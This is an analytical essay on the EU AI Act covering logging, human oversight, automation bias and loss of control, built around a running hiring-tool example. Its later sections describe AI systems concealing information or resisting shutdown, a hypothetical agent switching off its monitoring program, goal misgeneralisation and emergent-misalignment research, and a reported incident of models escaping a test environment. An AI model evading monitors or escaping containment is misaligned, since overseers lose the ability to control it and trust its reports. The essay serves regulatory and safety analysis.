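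Logging works well for Ana only if a developer thought to record whether the tool found any dates. If the firm then looks at its warnings every week, it might discover that the tool found no dates in 200 applications and fix the software before anybody complains. Without that record, Ana's entry would contain only a low score, like those of hundreds of other applicants. The introduction to the ISO draft says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and the European draft accordingly has a clause on reassessing which events to log.

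Ben's entry shows nothing wrong, but the investigator can load version 3.2, remove the career break from his application and score it again. If the score rises from 66 to 74, the break kept him off the shortlist. The expert group wrote its checklist with this kind of comparison in mind. It works only if the firm has kept both the application and the old version of the tool, and if reruns give the same score. Article 18, which sets the ten-year period, lists documents but not the model itself. The firm could therefore keep every record on that list and still have deleted the model needed to explain Ben's score.

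Many log entries together can also reveal patterns that a single entry would not. In the earlier example of a feedback loop, the tool shortlisted four of the 100 applicants with long career breaks (4%) and 96 of the other 900 (nearly 11%). The gap could be chance for one vacancy, but that is unlikely if the figures are similar for ten vacancies in a row. The pattern alone doesn't prove discrimination, since the firm might reply that people with career breaks have less experience, but it gives the investigator a reason to try the experiment with Ben's application.

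To see the pattern, the investigator has to know who took a career break. A firm that removes such details from its logs to protect applicants' privacy makes it harder to tell whether the tool treats them unfairly.

### Agents that call other software

The log of a language-model agent is longer, because one task can involve dozens of steps in different companies' programs. Suppose the shop chain opens pharmacies and asks an agent to shortlist pharmacists. The agent reads an application, queries the official register of pharmacists and gets no reply within 30 seconds. It marks the applicant as unregistered and leaves her off the list, which a recruiter approves two minutes later.

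If the log records each of these steps with its time, an investigator can see that the register never returned a result, so the agent had no evidence that the applicant was unregistered. That is a better explanation than Ben's entry gives. But the log might not show whether the recruiter had told the agent to drop anyone it could not verify, or whether the recruiter knew about the failed query when approving the list.

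*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. These logs typically record inputs, outputs, calls to other software, model versions and errors. But according to the paper, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation, oversight that people do not really exercise, or mistakes that nobody corrects. It calls the lack of information about how people and AI systems interact the "interaction-trace gap", and proposes a minimum record of these interactions.

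This is convincing advice to companies, since the most important question about the pharmacist is who decided to treat silence as a "no". It is more doubtful that Article 12 already requires it. The legislators required logs to identify the people who verify a result, but only for remote biometric identification. A provider of hiring software could argue that the legislators would have written the same for hiring if they had wanted it. The paper's supporters could answer that a deployer cannot monitor an agent properly without knowing what its own staff delegated and approved. The standards may settle some of this, because the ISO draft includes human interventions among its triggers.

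Another organisation may also hold part of the evidence. The operator of the pharmacist register might have a log showing that the server was down that morning, but the retention duties cover only logs that the software firm or the chain controls. Investigators also have to match entries from different systems. The ISO draft requires logging functions to make related entries traceable to one another where this is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible, but it only recommends timestamps. If two clocks differ by a minute, investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent decided before or after the register failed.

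Nannini and colleagues warn about agents whose drift can't be traced. An agent that calls the same three programs in the same order every time is fairly easy to follow. But if an agent chooses new tools and changes its methods from week to week, the firm may not know in advance which events to log.

### Events and reasons

A log entry usually records what happened but not why, which arguably falls short of the "traceability" originally promised. The ISO draft's examples of log contents include inputs, outputs, decisions and error messages, but not the reasons for decisions.

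The firm could close much of this gap if its scoring program simply adds and subtracts points. The program can then log each step, such as 12 points for retail experience and minus 8 for the career break. Ben's entry would show how his score was calculated, and the firm would have found the fault on the first day. Article 12 does not explicitly require this, and a firm that prefers not to know about such faults has little reason to do it.

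Language models are harder to trace because their answers don't come from a short list of additions. Many models write out steps before they answer, and an agent's log can include these steps, but they may leave out something that influenced the result. A log containing the sentence "this applicant has limited experience" proves only that the model generated that sentence. The career break may still have lowered the score, and the investigator would need to repeat the experiment with the altered application to find out.

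The objection is therefore right about single entries, but logs are still useful for understanding decisions. Scientists also often start with a record of events and find the causes by experiment. An investigator can use logs to decide which cases to examine and which version to test, and without them might not know that the tool had ranked Ben. However, the Act doesn't clearly require anyone to keep the other things the experiment needs.

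Logs also help only if somebody reads them. According to the ISO draft, their benefits depend on good data, proper access and people who can interpret the entries. One vacancy produces at least 1,000 entries, too many for a recruiter to read one by one, so the chain needs a summary that shows, for example, how many applications triggered a warning. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs, which should make such a summary easier to produce.

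All three faulty versions of the hiring tool from the first section could comply with Article 12. One could accurately log the low scores it gives to parents, another its failures to find employment dates, and the third the 100 names it delivers without reasons. Article 12 does not require anyone to fix these faults, but it gives people a better chance of discovering them afterwards. In that limited sense, it has more to do with oversight than with engineering quality.

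Mainly the provider, the deployer and the authorities can use that chance. The Act gives Ben no right to see the log, but under Article 86 he can ask the chain for a clear explanation of the tool's role in its decision and of the decision's main elements. With an entry like his, the chain could tell him only that he scored 66 and needed 70.

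## Human oversight

An investigator who reads the logs in December may discover that the hiring tool treated Ben unfairly in March. Human oversight is supposed to let a recruiter notice the problem while the tool is ranking applicants, and then overrule the tool or stop it. Article 14 of the AI Act covers the means of doing this, but several experiments suggest that people who have those means often fail to correct an AI system's mistakes.

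### From "AI autonomy" to a stop button

In its December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence put human oversight under the heading "Governance of AI Autonomy". A footnote described five levels of autonomy. At the first, a program reacts to inputs according to rules its developers wrote. At the fourth, people set the goals and the system chooses its own actions or plans. The group wanted people to intervene more, or earlier, in systems that had a greater effect on society. It also wanted people who use AI at work to be free to depart from its recommendations. A recruiter, for example, could interview someone the tool had ranked 300th without being penalised.

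The final guidelines of April 2019 named three forms of oversight, which a summary by TALP (2019), a research centre in Barcelona, lists as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when necessary. A human in command decides when and how to use the system, if at all. At the shop chain, these might be a recruiter who approves each name, a supervisor who checks the figures every week, and a personnel director who decides not to use the tool for senior jobs. (Usage varies. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the job site Jobindex, has "human-out-of-the-loop" as its third type.)

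The European Commission gave four examples of oversight in its 2020 White Paper:

- A person reviews a decision before it takes effect. For instance, only a person may reject an application for social security benefits.
- The decision takes effect immediately, but a person can review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card.
- A person monitors the system and can switch it off, for example with a stop button in a driverless car.
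- The designers limit the system in advance, so that the car stops by itself when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

"Human oversight" is a slightly odd name for the last of these, since it works even if nobody in the car is paying attention. The examples also offer very different levels of protection. If the shop chain had to review every rejection before sending it, somebody would have to look at 900 applications. If it only had to offer a review afterwards, Ben would have to request one, and the job might be gone by then.

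### What the provider and the deployer must do

The legislators did not choose between these forms of oversight. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. It must also suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

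A provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The software firm might build a screen that shows every applicant's score and instruct the chain to have a recruiter read 50 rejected applications for each vacancy.

Under Article 26, the chain must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the firm's instructions and suspend use of the tool if risks or malfunctions arise, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). Authority matters as much as training, because a recruiter who needs a manager's signature to add each name to the shortlist will probably add few.

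Article 14 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the version of the hiring tool that delivers 100 names without scores or reasons.

| The overseer must be able to | What a recruiter would need | The tool that delivers 100 bare names |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A list of known weaknesses, such as two-column CVs, and a summary of scores and warnings | Gives the recruiter almost nothing to monitor |
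| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning, ideally on the screen where the recruiter approves the list | Could comply with a paragraph in the manual |
| Interpret the output correctly | Scores, and an explanation of what they mean | Provides neither |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Access to all 1,000 applications | Lets the recruiter drop names but not find better ones |
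| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A button that halts the ranking without losing any applications | Requires a telephone call to the software firm |

The legislators saw a particular danger of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, in systems that only make recommendations, such as the hiring tool. That seems right, because a person who believes they are making the decision may not notice how rarely they disagree with the tool.

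The tool that shows only names would clearly fail Article 14. But the tool that copies the old recruiters' habits could have a clear interface, full access to every application and a working stop button. Recruiters could then overrule it at any time, though they might see no reason to, since its results favour the same people they do.

For remote biometric identification, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" is important. If each person would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches and they work independently, both will confirm only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if the second person sees the first one's answer and usually agrees with it, the figure could be close to 40%.

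The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest.

### What the draft standard adds

JTC 21 is covering oversight in EN 18229-3, the third part of its "trustworthiness framework". In March 2026, it still combined oversight with transparency, according to a Serbian catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC project. On 7 August, the German standards body published a draft that covers only oversight, and it took comments on the CEN-CENELEC text until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC have not yet published a final version. An international guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was also unfinished in July, when Portail Qualité listed both projects.

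The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's scope statement mentions guidance as well as requirements. The table of contents, also from CEN-CENELEC, begins with risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe". For the hiring tool, the timeframe could be the time between the ranking and the rejection emails. If the emails go out within a minute, even an excellent recruiter can't prevent an unfair rejection, but a three-day delay would cause the chain little inconvenience.

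The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The first and third resemble the White Paper's examples of review afterwards and live monitoring, and the second falls between them. Alerts would suit Ana's case well, because a recruiter would not have to search 1,000 applications for CVs the tool had misread.

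Other clauses cover overloaded overseers and situations where a person can't technically intervene in real time, and limit how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer. Without such limits, the software firm could sell a poor tool and tell the chain's recruiters to catch its mistakes. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A recruiter might disregard a score, override it by moving an applicant up the list, or reverse it by inviting someone the chain had already rejected.

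The draft also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, while Article 14 mentions only awareness. If the final standard requires a test, companies that follow it will have to check whether their overseers rely too much on the system, which is much more useful than a warning in a manual.

Companies that can't wait for the standard can turn to national guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, published a guide to Article 14 in December 2025, but following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

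### Whether overseers catch errors

Research had cast doubt on human oversight even before the legislators finished the Act. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world, including the Commission's 2021 proposal. Canada, for example, required a person to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. Washington State required "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition. Green also reviewed research on how people use algorithms, and found that the vast majority of studies suggested people could not reliably do what such policies expected of them.

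He also argued that oversight rules can make matters worse, because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame from the agency and the seller to the employee overseeing the system. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) mentions a finding that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a person is involved. That trust is misplaced if the person rarely catches errors.

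Green wanted government agencies to justify each use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. His review is several years old and mostly concerns public bodies, so it does not establish how recruiters work with current software.

A large experiment by the Commission's own research centre is closer to the hiring tool example. For a study published in 2024, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations, some from a system programmed to be fair and some from one that discriminated. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with volunteers from the experiment, experts on fair AI and policymakers, according to the Commission's summary.

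The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, a group within the research centre, 2025). So the choice of system affected the outcome, and the people checking it did not filter out the unfair advice.

The participants "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024), so automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, is not the obvious explanation. They couldn't or didn't distinguish good advice from bad, and a warning against over-reliance would do little to fix that.

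Other studies found that people followed AI much more closely. *BiasLab* (2026) describes one in which people chose between job candidates with recommendations from an AI system that favoured certain racial groups. They picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates. The biased advice therefore made people's decisions worse.

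Medical evidence supports this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal paper, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This does not mean that AI made them worse doctors overall. If they had made 100 errors alone and 60 with AI, about 27 of the 60 would have come from trusting the AI, but patients would still have been better off.

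Better software may also make people less attentive. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes an earlier study of recruiters that found signs of "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. Article 15 of the Act requires companies to make systems accurate, but an accurate system gives its overseers fewer reasons to stay alert.

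These results are a good reason not to count on a recruiter to correct an unfair tool, but I don't think they show that oversight is useless. The experiments mostly concern one person judging one recommendation at a time, and a supervisor who compares hundreds of decisions may notice what that person would miss.

### A recruiter checks the shortlist

Suppose a recruiter at the shop chain treats fair and unfair recommendations alike, as participants did in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. As in the feedback-loop example, the faulty tool shortlists four of the 100 parents with long career breaks. A fair tool would shortlist about ten, assuming the parents are as well qualified as the other applicants.

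The recruiter replaces ten names on the faulty tool's shortlist with ten of the 900 rejected applicants, for reasons unrelated to career breaks. On average, this removes 0.4 parents and adds about 1.1, since 96 of the 900 are parents. The final list contains about five parents instead of four. If a recruiter made the same number of changes to the fair tool's list, it would contain about ten parents.

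The recruiter has overridden the tool ten times, and anyone reading the records would think the oversight was active. Yet most of the unfairness remains. To remove it, the recruiter would have to know about the pattern and look for parents among the rejected applications. The screen could help by showing how often the tool shortlists applicants with long career breaks and how often it shortlists those without, a difference that a list of individual scores would not show.

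At Jobindex, recruiters supplement the AI's recommendations with manual searches. These can find candidates the software missed, but if the recruiters tend to favour the same kinds of people as the software does, they may miss those candidates too.

### Whether the law requires success

If the recruiter misses the pattern, it isn't clear that anyone has breached Article 14. On one reading, the article requires only that people have the means to oversee the system. Its fourth paragraph lists what they must be "enabled" to do, and under its second, oversight must "aim" to reduce risks. The software firm can't control how carefully the chain's recruiters read, so it would be strange to fine the firm for a tired recruiter's mistake.

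*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* holds that Article 14 "requires that a human be able to override", not that a person be present. It describes the clinicians' errors as a failure that the provision on automation bias anticipates but cannot prevent. A person can know that people trust machines too much and still do it. The provision is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

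The opposing reading starts from the word "effectively" in Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this article with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under the GDPR, it matters whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 requires that the person be able to oversee the system meaningfully. A recruiter who approves every list without reading it takes part in the decision but doesn't oversee the system. A supervisor who only monitors the results and steps in when something looks wrong may protect applicants better.

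Supporters of this reading can also point to Article 26, which requires overseers to be competent and trained. That requirement would make little sense if the legislators didn't care whether overseers succeeded. But training doesn't guarantee success either, as the experienced recruiters who did worse with better AI show. The chain could hire good people, train them well and give them full authority, and they might still approve nearly every shortlist.

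Article 9, on risk management, is a better basis for the reply. VDE explains that oversight is one of the controls a provider must implement and verify within its risk management system. If the software firm writes in its risk file that recruiters will correct any unfair ranking of parents, and relies on them to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it needs some evidence that they can. Without it, the firm should fix the tool. The argument is weaker if the firm never identified the risk to parents, though an authority could reply that the risk was foreseeable.

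According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the evidence is likely to come from methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments with real overseers. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that someone has told the recruiters about their tendency to trust AI too much. An experiment would be more demanding. The firm could place 20 strong applicants with career breaks among the 1,000, make sure the tool rejects them, and count how many the recruiters reinstate. If they reinstate three, the firm can't reasonably treat their oversight as protection against this fault.

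*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly judges oversight by whether it reduces harm. In its hiring example, a system trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100%, and the main risk is that it underrates people's suitability. The lack of feedback on rejected applicants makes this harm hard to measure. Planted applications make it easier, because the testers choose in advance which ones deserve to succeed.

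The means-only reading is probably right that an authority could not show a breach of Article 14 just by finding one bad rejection that a recruiter had approved. The authority would have a much better case if tests showed that hardly anyone could catch such mistakes with the screen the firm had designed, because people could not then "effectively" oversee the system. Until December 2027 this is mostly a matter for contracts, so a chain that wants proof that oversight works should ask for it before buying the tool.

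### A system that works against its overseer

These measures assume that the system does not interfere with oversight. A recruiter depends on the tool for scores and warnings, and a stop button helps only if pressing it halts the program. Article 14 covers human misuse and over-reliance, and Article 15 covers attacks by outsiders. Neither mentions a system that conceals information from its overseer or resists being stopped.

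Some assumptions about oversight fail even when nothing is working against the people involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in September 2025. The paper covers automated systems in general, and one of the flawed assumptions it lists is that these systems will hand control to people in unusual cases. The hiring tool did not do so with Ana's CV because its makers had not programmed it to refer CVs with missing dates to a person.

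Recital 73 is the closest the Act comes to addressing the problem of an uncooperative system. Under this recital, systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that they cannot override and should respond to the human operator. VDE presents such constraints as mandatory for providers, but a recital cannot impose that obligation.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research judged that 27 of these directly address risks specific to AI. Eight of the 27 are in Article 14, on matters such as automation bias and a missing stop function. Schnitzer and colleagues found that none of the 27 explicitly addresses emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that nobody designed into the system. They note that the list is a minimum, because Article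 9 also obliges providers to look for other foreseeable risks.

The general wording of Article 14 could still cover some uncooperative systems. The stop procedure must allow the system "to come to a halt in a safe state". If a system kept running after somebody pressed the stop button, its provider would have trouble showing compliance, whatever the cause. Overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which is broad enough to include misleading output.

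Concealment by the system is harder to deal with than a broken stop button, because a recruiter won't press even a working button if everything on the screen looks normal. The provider can reasonably assume that the screen shows what the program calculated if the program only adds up points, but would need evidence that the screen is accurate if the system plans its own actions and writes its own reports. Article 14 does not specifically require a test for concealment, whereas the voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models covers deception during evaluations and lists loss of control as a risk.

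## Model goals and loss of control

An AI system can have a clear interface and a working stop button and still pursue the wrong goal. Two parts of the AI Act come closest to regulating a system's goals. One requires providers of high-risk systems to document what they designed the system to optimise for. The other requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", and a voluntary code lists loss of control as one of these risks.

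### What the provider has to write down

The European Commission's White Paper footnote on documenting "what the model shall optimise for" reached the final law almost unchanged. *Annex IV*, the Act's list of technical documentation, requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much the different parameters matter.

Other entries in the annex make this one more useful. The table shows how the software firm might honestly fill in four of them for the tool that copies the old recruiters' habits.

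| Entry in Annex IV | The firm's answer |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Help recruiters find the applicants best able to do the job |
| What the system is designed to optimise for | Agreement with the chain's past hiring decisions |
| Why the performance measures are appropriate | The recruiters are experienced, so agreeing with them is a sign of quality |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes | The tool may repeat habits found in past decisions |

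An inspector could spot the mismatch within minutes by comparing the first two answers, without running the tool. But the annex does not require those answers to agree, so an authority that wants the tool changed has to rely on another article, such as the one on risk management, data or accuracy.

Annex XI, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, has a similar entry for general-purpose models. A chatbot's developer could truthfully write that it trained the model to predict the next word and then to give answers that people rate highly. A regulator would learn little from this about how the model behaves when nobody is rating it.

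Both annexes cover only what the developers designed the system to optimise for, but a system can learn to optimise for something else.

### Why a system can learn a different goal

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a program by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

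Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the training could not distinguish between the two goals. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in new conditions but doesn't pursue the goal its makers intended. The fault became much rarer when the team moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

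The hiring tool had a different fault, because it learned its target well but the software firm had chosen the wrong one. The makers of the CoinRun program chose the right target and could have truthfully written "collecting the coin" in their documentation.

A hiring tool could fail in the same way as the game. Suppose the firm corrects its mistake and trains the tool to predict job performance. Most of the chain's best employees worked at its large city-centre shop and tended to live nearby. That shop gave new staff a month of training, instead of the two days given elsewhere. The tool can therefore predict performance quite well by favouring city-centre postcodes. When the chain opens ten shops in small towns, all with a month of training, the tool ranks local applicants low for no good reason. The Annex IV entry, "later job performance", still accurately describes what the firm designed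 the tool to predict.

The firm could test for this fault as the researchers did with the coin, using cases in which postcode is a misleading guide to performance, such as good employees who lived far from the centre.

The 2022 experiments used CoinRun, a small game, and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues studied a much more capable system, GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models. They trained it further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had neither asked for nor been told about. Although the examples contained only programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions on other subjects, saying for instance that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. The trained model's rate was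 lower on a wider set of questions.

For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on similar code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile. The developers could accurately have described both copies as optimised to reproduce insecure code, so no one could have used that description to tell which copy was dangerous.

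"Goal" is a loose word for what these experiments measured. The researchers observed behaviour in new situations and did not find a goal written down inside the program. Evidence of that behaviour may be enough for a regulator, because the behaviour causes the harm.

### Forty sources of risk

If the requirements for high-risk systems dealt with learned goals, those goals should appear in a list of the risks behind the requirements. Schnitzer and colleagues compiled such a list in their September 2026 analysis. They first split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements, using words such as "shall" and "may" to find the boundaries. They then removed statements that impose no duty on companies, for example because they only grant permission or address the Commission, which left the 87 requirements mentioned in the previous section.

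The four raters reported their confidence in each judgement, and more confident votes counted for more. They found that 27 requirements (31%) directly address AI-specific risks, 40 (46%) require a company to set up or run a process, and 20 (23%) require it to produce documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, fell into the process group.

When the raters thought a requirement addressed a risk, they also named the risk. The team merged their 107 labels into 40 sources of risk and kept only those it could trace to the wording of the law. The list includes inaccurate data labels, automation bias, data poisoning and the lack of a way to stop the system. Thirty-nine of the 40 clearly do not concern a system's own objectives. The other comes from Article 15's sentence on errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is about malfunctions, and the CoinRun program did not malfunction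 when it ran past the coin.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. All four raters came from the same institution and had similar engineering backgrounds, and they agreed least often about which requirements address AI-specific risks. A lawyer might have sorted some requirements differently. But a different panel probably wouldn't have found a requirement about learned goals, because nothing in the articles' wording supports one.

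The requirements may still cover the effects of a wrong goal. The list includes "harmful data bias", based on Article 10, so an authority could object to the use of past hiring decisions as training data without discussing the tool's target. Article 9's duty to look for other foreseeable risks may also apply, because researchers have been publishing on goal misgeneralisation since 2022. How hard a small firm must look for it is left to the risk management standard, which is unfinished.

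### Whether the Act already treats machines as minds

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that the Act relies too heavily on terms borrowed from psychology to describe AI. In their view, these terms lead regulators to look for a mind where there is only a statistical process that people have configured.

The critique's best example is Article 5, which bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the critique, the word "purposefully" encourages an authority to ask what the system intended, when it would be more useful to ask what outputs a particular set-up produced and who chose that set-up. The critique also objects that Article 14 requires overseers to "understand" a system, as if it were a person. It reads Article 15's requirement that systems perform consistently throughout their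 "lifecycle" as a judgement of character.

These examples are not equally strong. Engineers speak of a washing machine's lifecycle without thinking of it as alive, and people have always needed to understand the machines they operate. The point about "purposefully" is stronger, but the same sentence in Article 5 also covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. An authority can therefore rely on the effect without showing what the system intended. The critique is a conceptual argument, and it acknowledges that it cannot show that different words would have led to different engineering.

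The critique and the research on learned goals agree on an important practical point, though they seem opposed. Lasser-Chere and colleagues warn that consistent behaviour under familiar conditions is no evidence of how a system will behave under new ones. The CoinRun program performed very well until the coin was moved. A rule about learned goals can therefore be written without assuming that a system wants anything. It could require the provider to find cases in which the intended target and a likely shortcut lead to different outputs, and to test what the system does in those cases. No article on high-risk systems explicitly requires this.

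### Control and alignment in the recitals

The law also addresses the subject in its chapter on general-purpose models. The expert group had cut a concern about alignment from its 2018 draft, but it returned in a different form in the Act's recitals in 2024. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

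The negotiators took the wording on control from the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text that the EU, the United States, China and other governments had signed at a summit in Britain in November 2023. The text they added it to is also non-binding.

"Human intent" is also narrower than the "human values" of the 2018 draft. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent email on request does what its user intends, but the fraud's victims would probably not consider it aligned with their values.

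The recital helps to interpret a duty that is binding, which applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Roughly, these are models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Article 51, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That many calculations would take about twelve days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ a second. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

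The threshold is based on the size of the training run, not the model's goals, so a small hiring tool with a badly chosen target will fall far below it.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks and their sources. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The article mentions neither alignment nor human control. To require developers to address loss of control, an authority therefore has to reason, with the recital as support, that it is a systemic risk they must assess and mitigate.

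### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET notes that this is one of four risks that companies that sign the code must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

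The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Signatories have to consider both when they look for sources of risk. The relevant capabilities include evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation. The propensities include misalignment with human intent and with human values, "lawlessness", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems and discriminatory bias.

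Suppose a developer has built a model that carries out long programming tasks on its own. The table shows how the steps of the Code's procedure would apply to one possible danger.

| Step | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Describe how the risk could come about | The model switches off a monitoring program because it slows the task down |
| Analyse | Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is | The model switches the monitor off in 12 of 1,000 trials |
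| Decide | Compare the result with its own criteria, adding a safety margin | The developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| Reduce | Add safeguards, then repeat the assessment | It moves the monitor to a computer that the model cannot reach, and tests again |
| Report | Justify the decision to the EU's AI Office before sale | It sends the results, with random samples of the model's outputs |

Signatories may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary until they have dealt with those risks. On paper this is a much stronger commitment than anything in Annex IV, under which a provider can describe a bad target and still proceed.

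But the developer decides what "acceptable" means. The Code requires it to define measurable risk levels and justify them. For loss of control, it must define these levels in terms of a model's capabilities and "may additionally" consider the model's propensities. A developer could therefore set its limit at the ability to switch off a well-protected monitor when told to, and find that its own model lacks that ability. It should still include in its analysis the 12 trials in which the model switched off an ordinary monitor without any instruction, but it could judge the risk acceptable despite them.

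At a rate of 12 in 1,000, a model that customers give a million tasks a day would switch off about 12 monitors every day, even if only one task in 1,000 resembled the test.

The Code's requirements on stated goals also go further than those in the two annexes. Signatories must give the AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, which of them take priority, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. They must also test the model's propensities, using open-ended tests designed to reveal unexpected behaviour. The AI Office can then compare the behaviour a developer intended with the behaviour its model learned. The binding articles on high-risk systems don't provide for this comparison.

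The Code still does little for a rejected job applicant, because developers have to consider discriminatory bias only as a possible source of large-scale harm. Bias in one company's shortlist would not qualify, but a model that marked down applicants for career breaks in thousands of hiring tools at once might.

### Who signed, and what signing means

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list includes no leading Chinese developer. In August 2025, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories and noted that Meta would not sign. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models above the threshold, so the number of signatories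 matters less than it seems.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, for example, could design its own method of assessing systemic risk and defend it.

Signatories have an easier time, but the Code gives them limited legal protection. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Following it also does not create a presumption of conformity, because the Code is not a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

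### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

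The AI Office has few people for this work. Days before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. To compensate, the office has opened channels for complaints from the public, from companies that build on other companies' models, and from whistleblowers. The software firm could use the channel for companies if the developer of its language model withheld documentation.

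An incident in July had already shown why outside information matters. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, as 高 reports.

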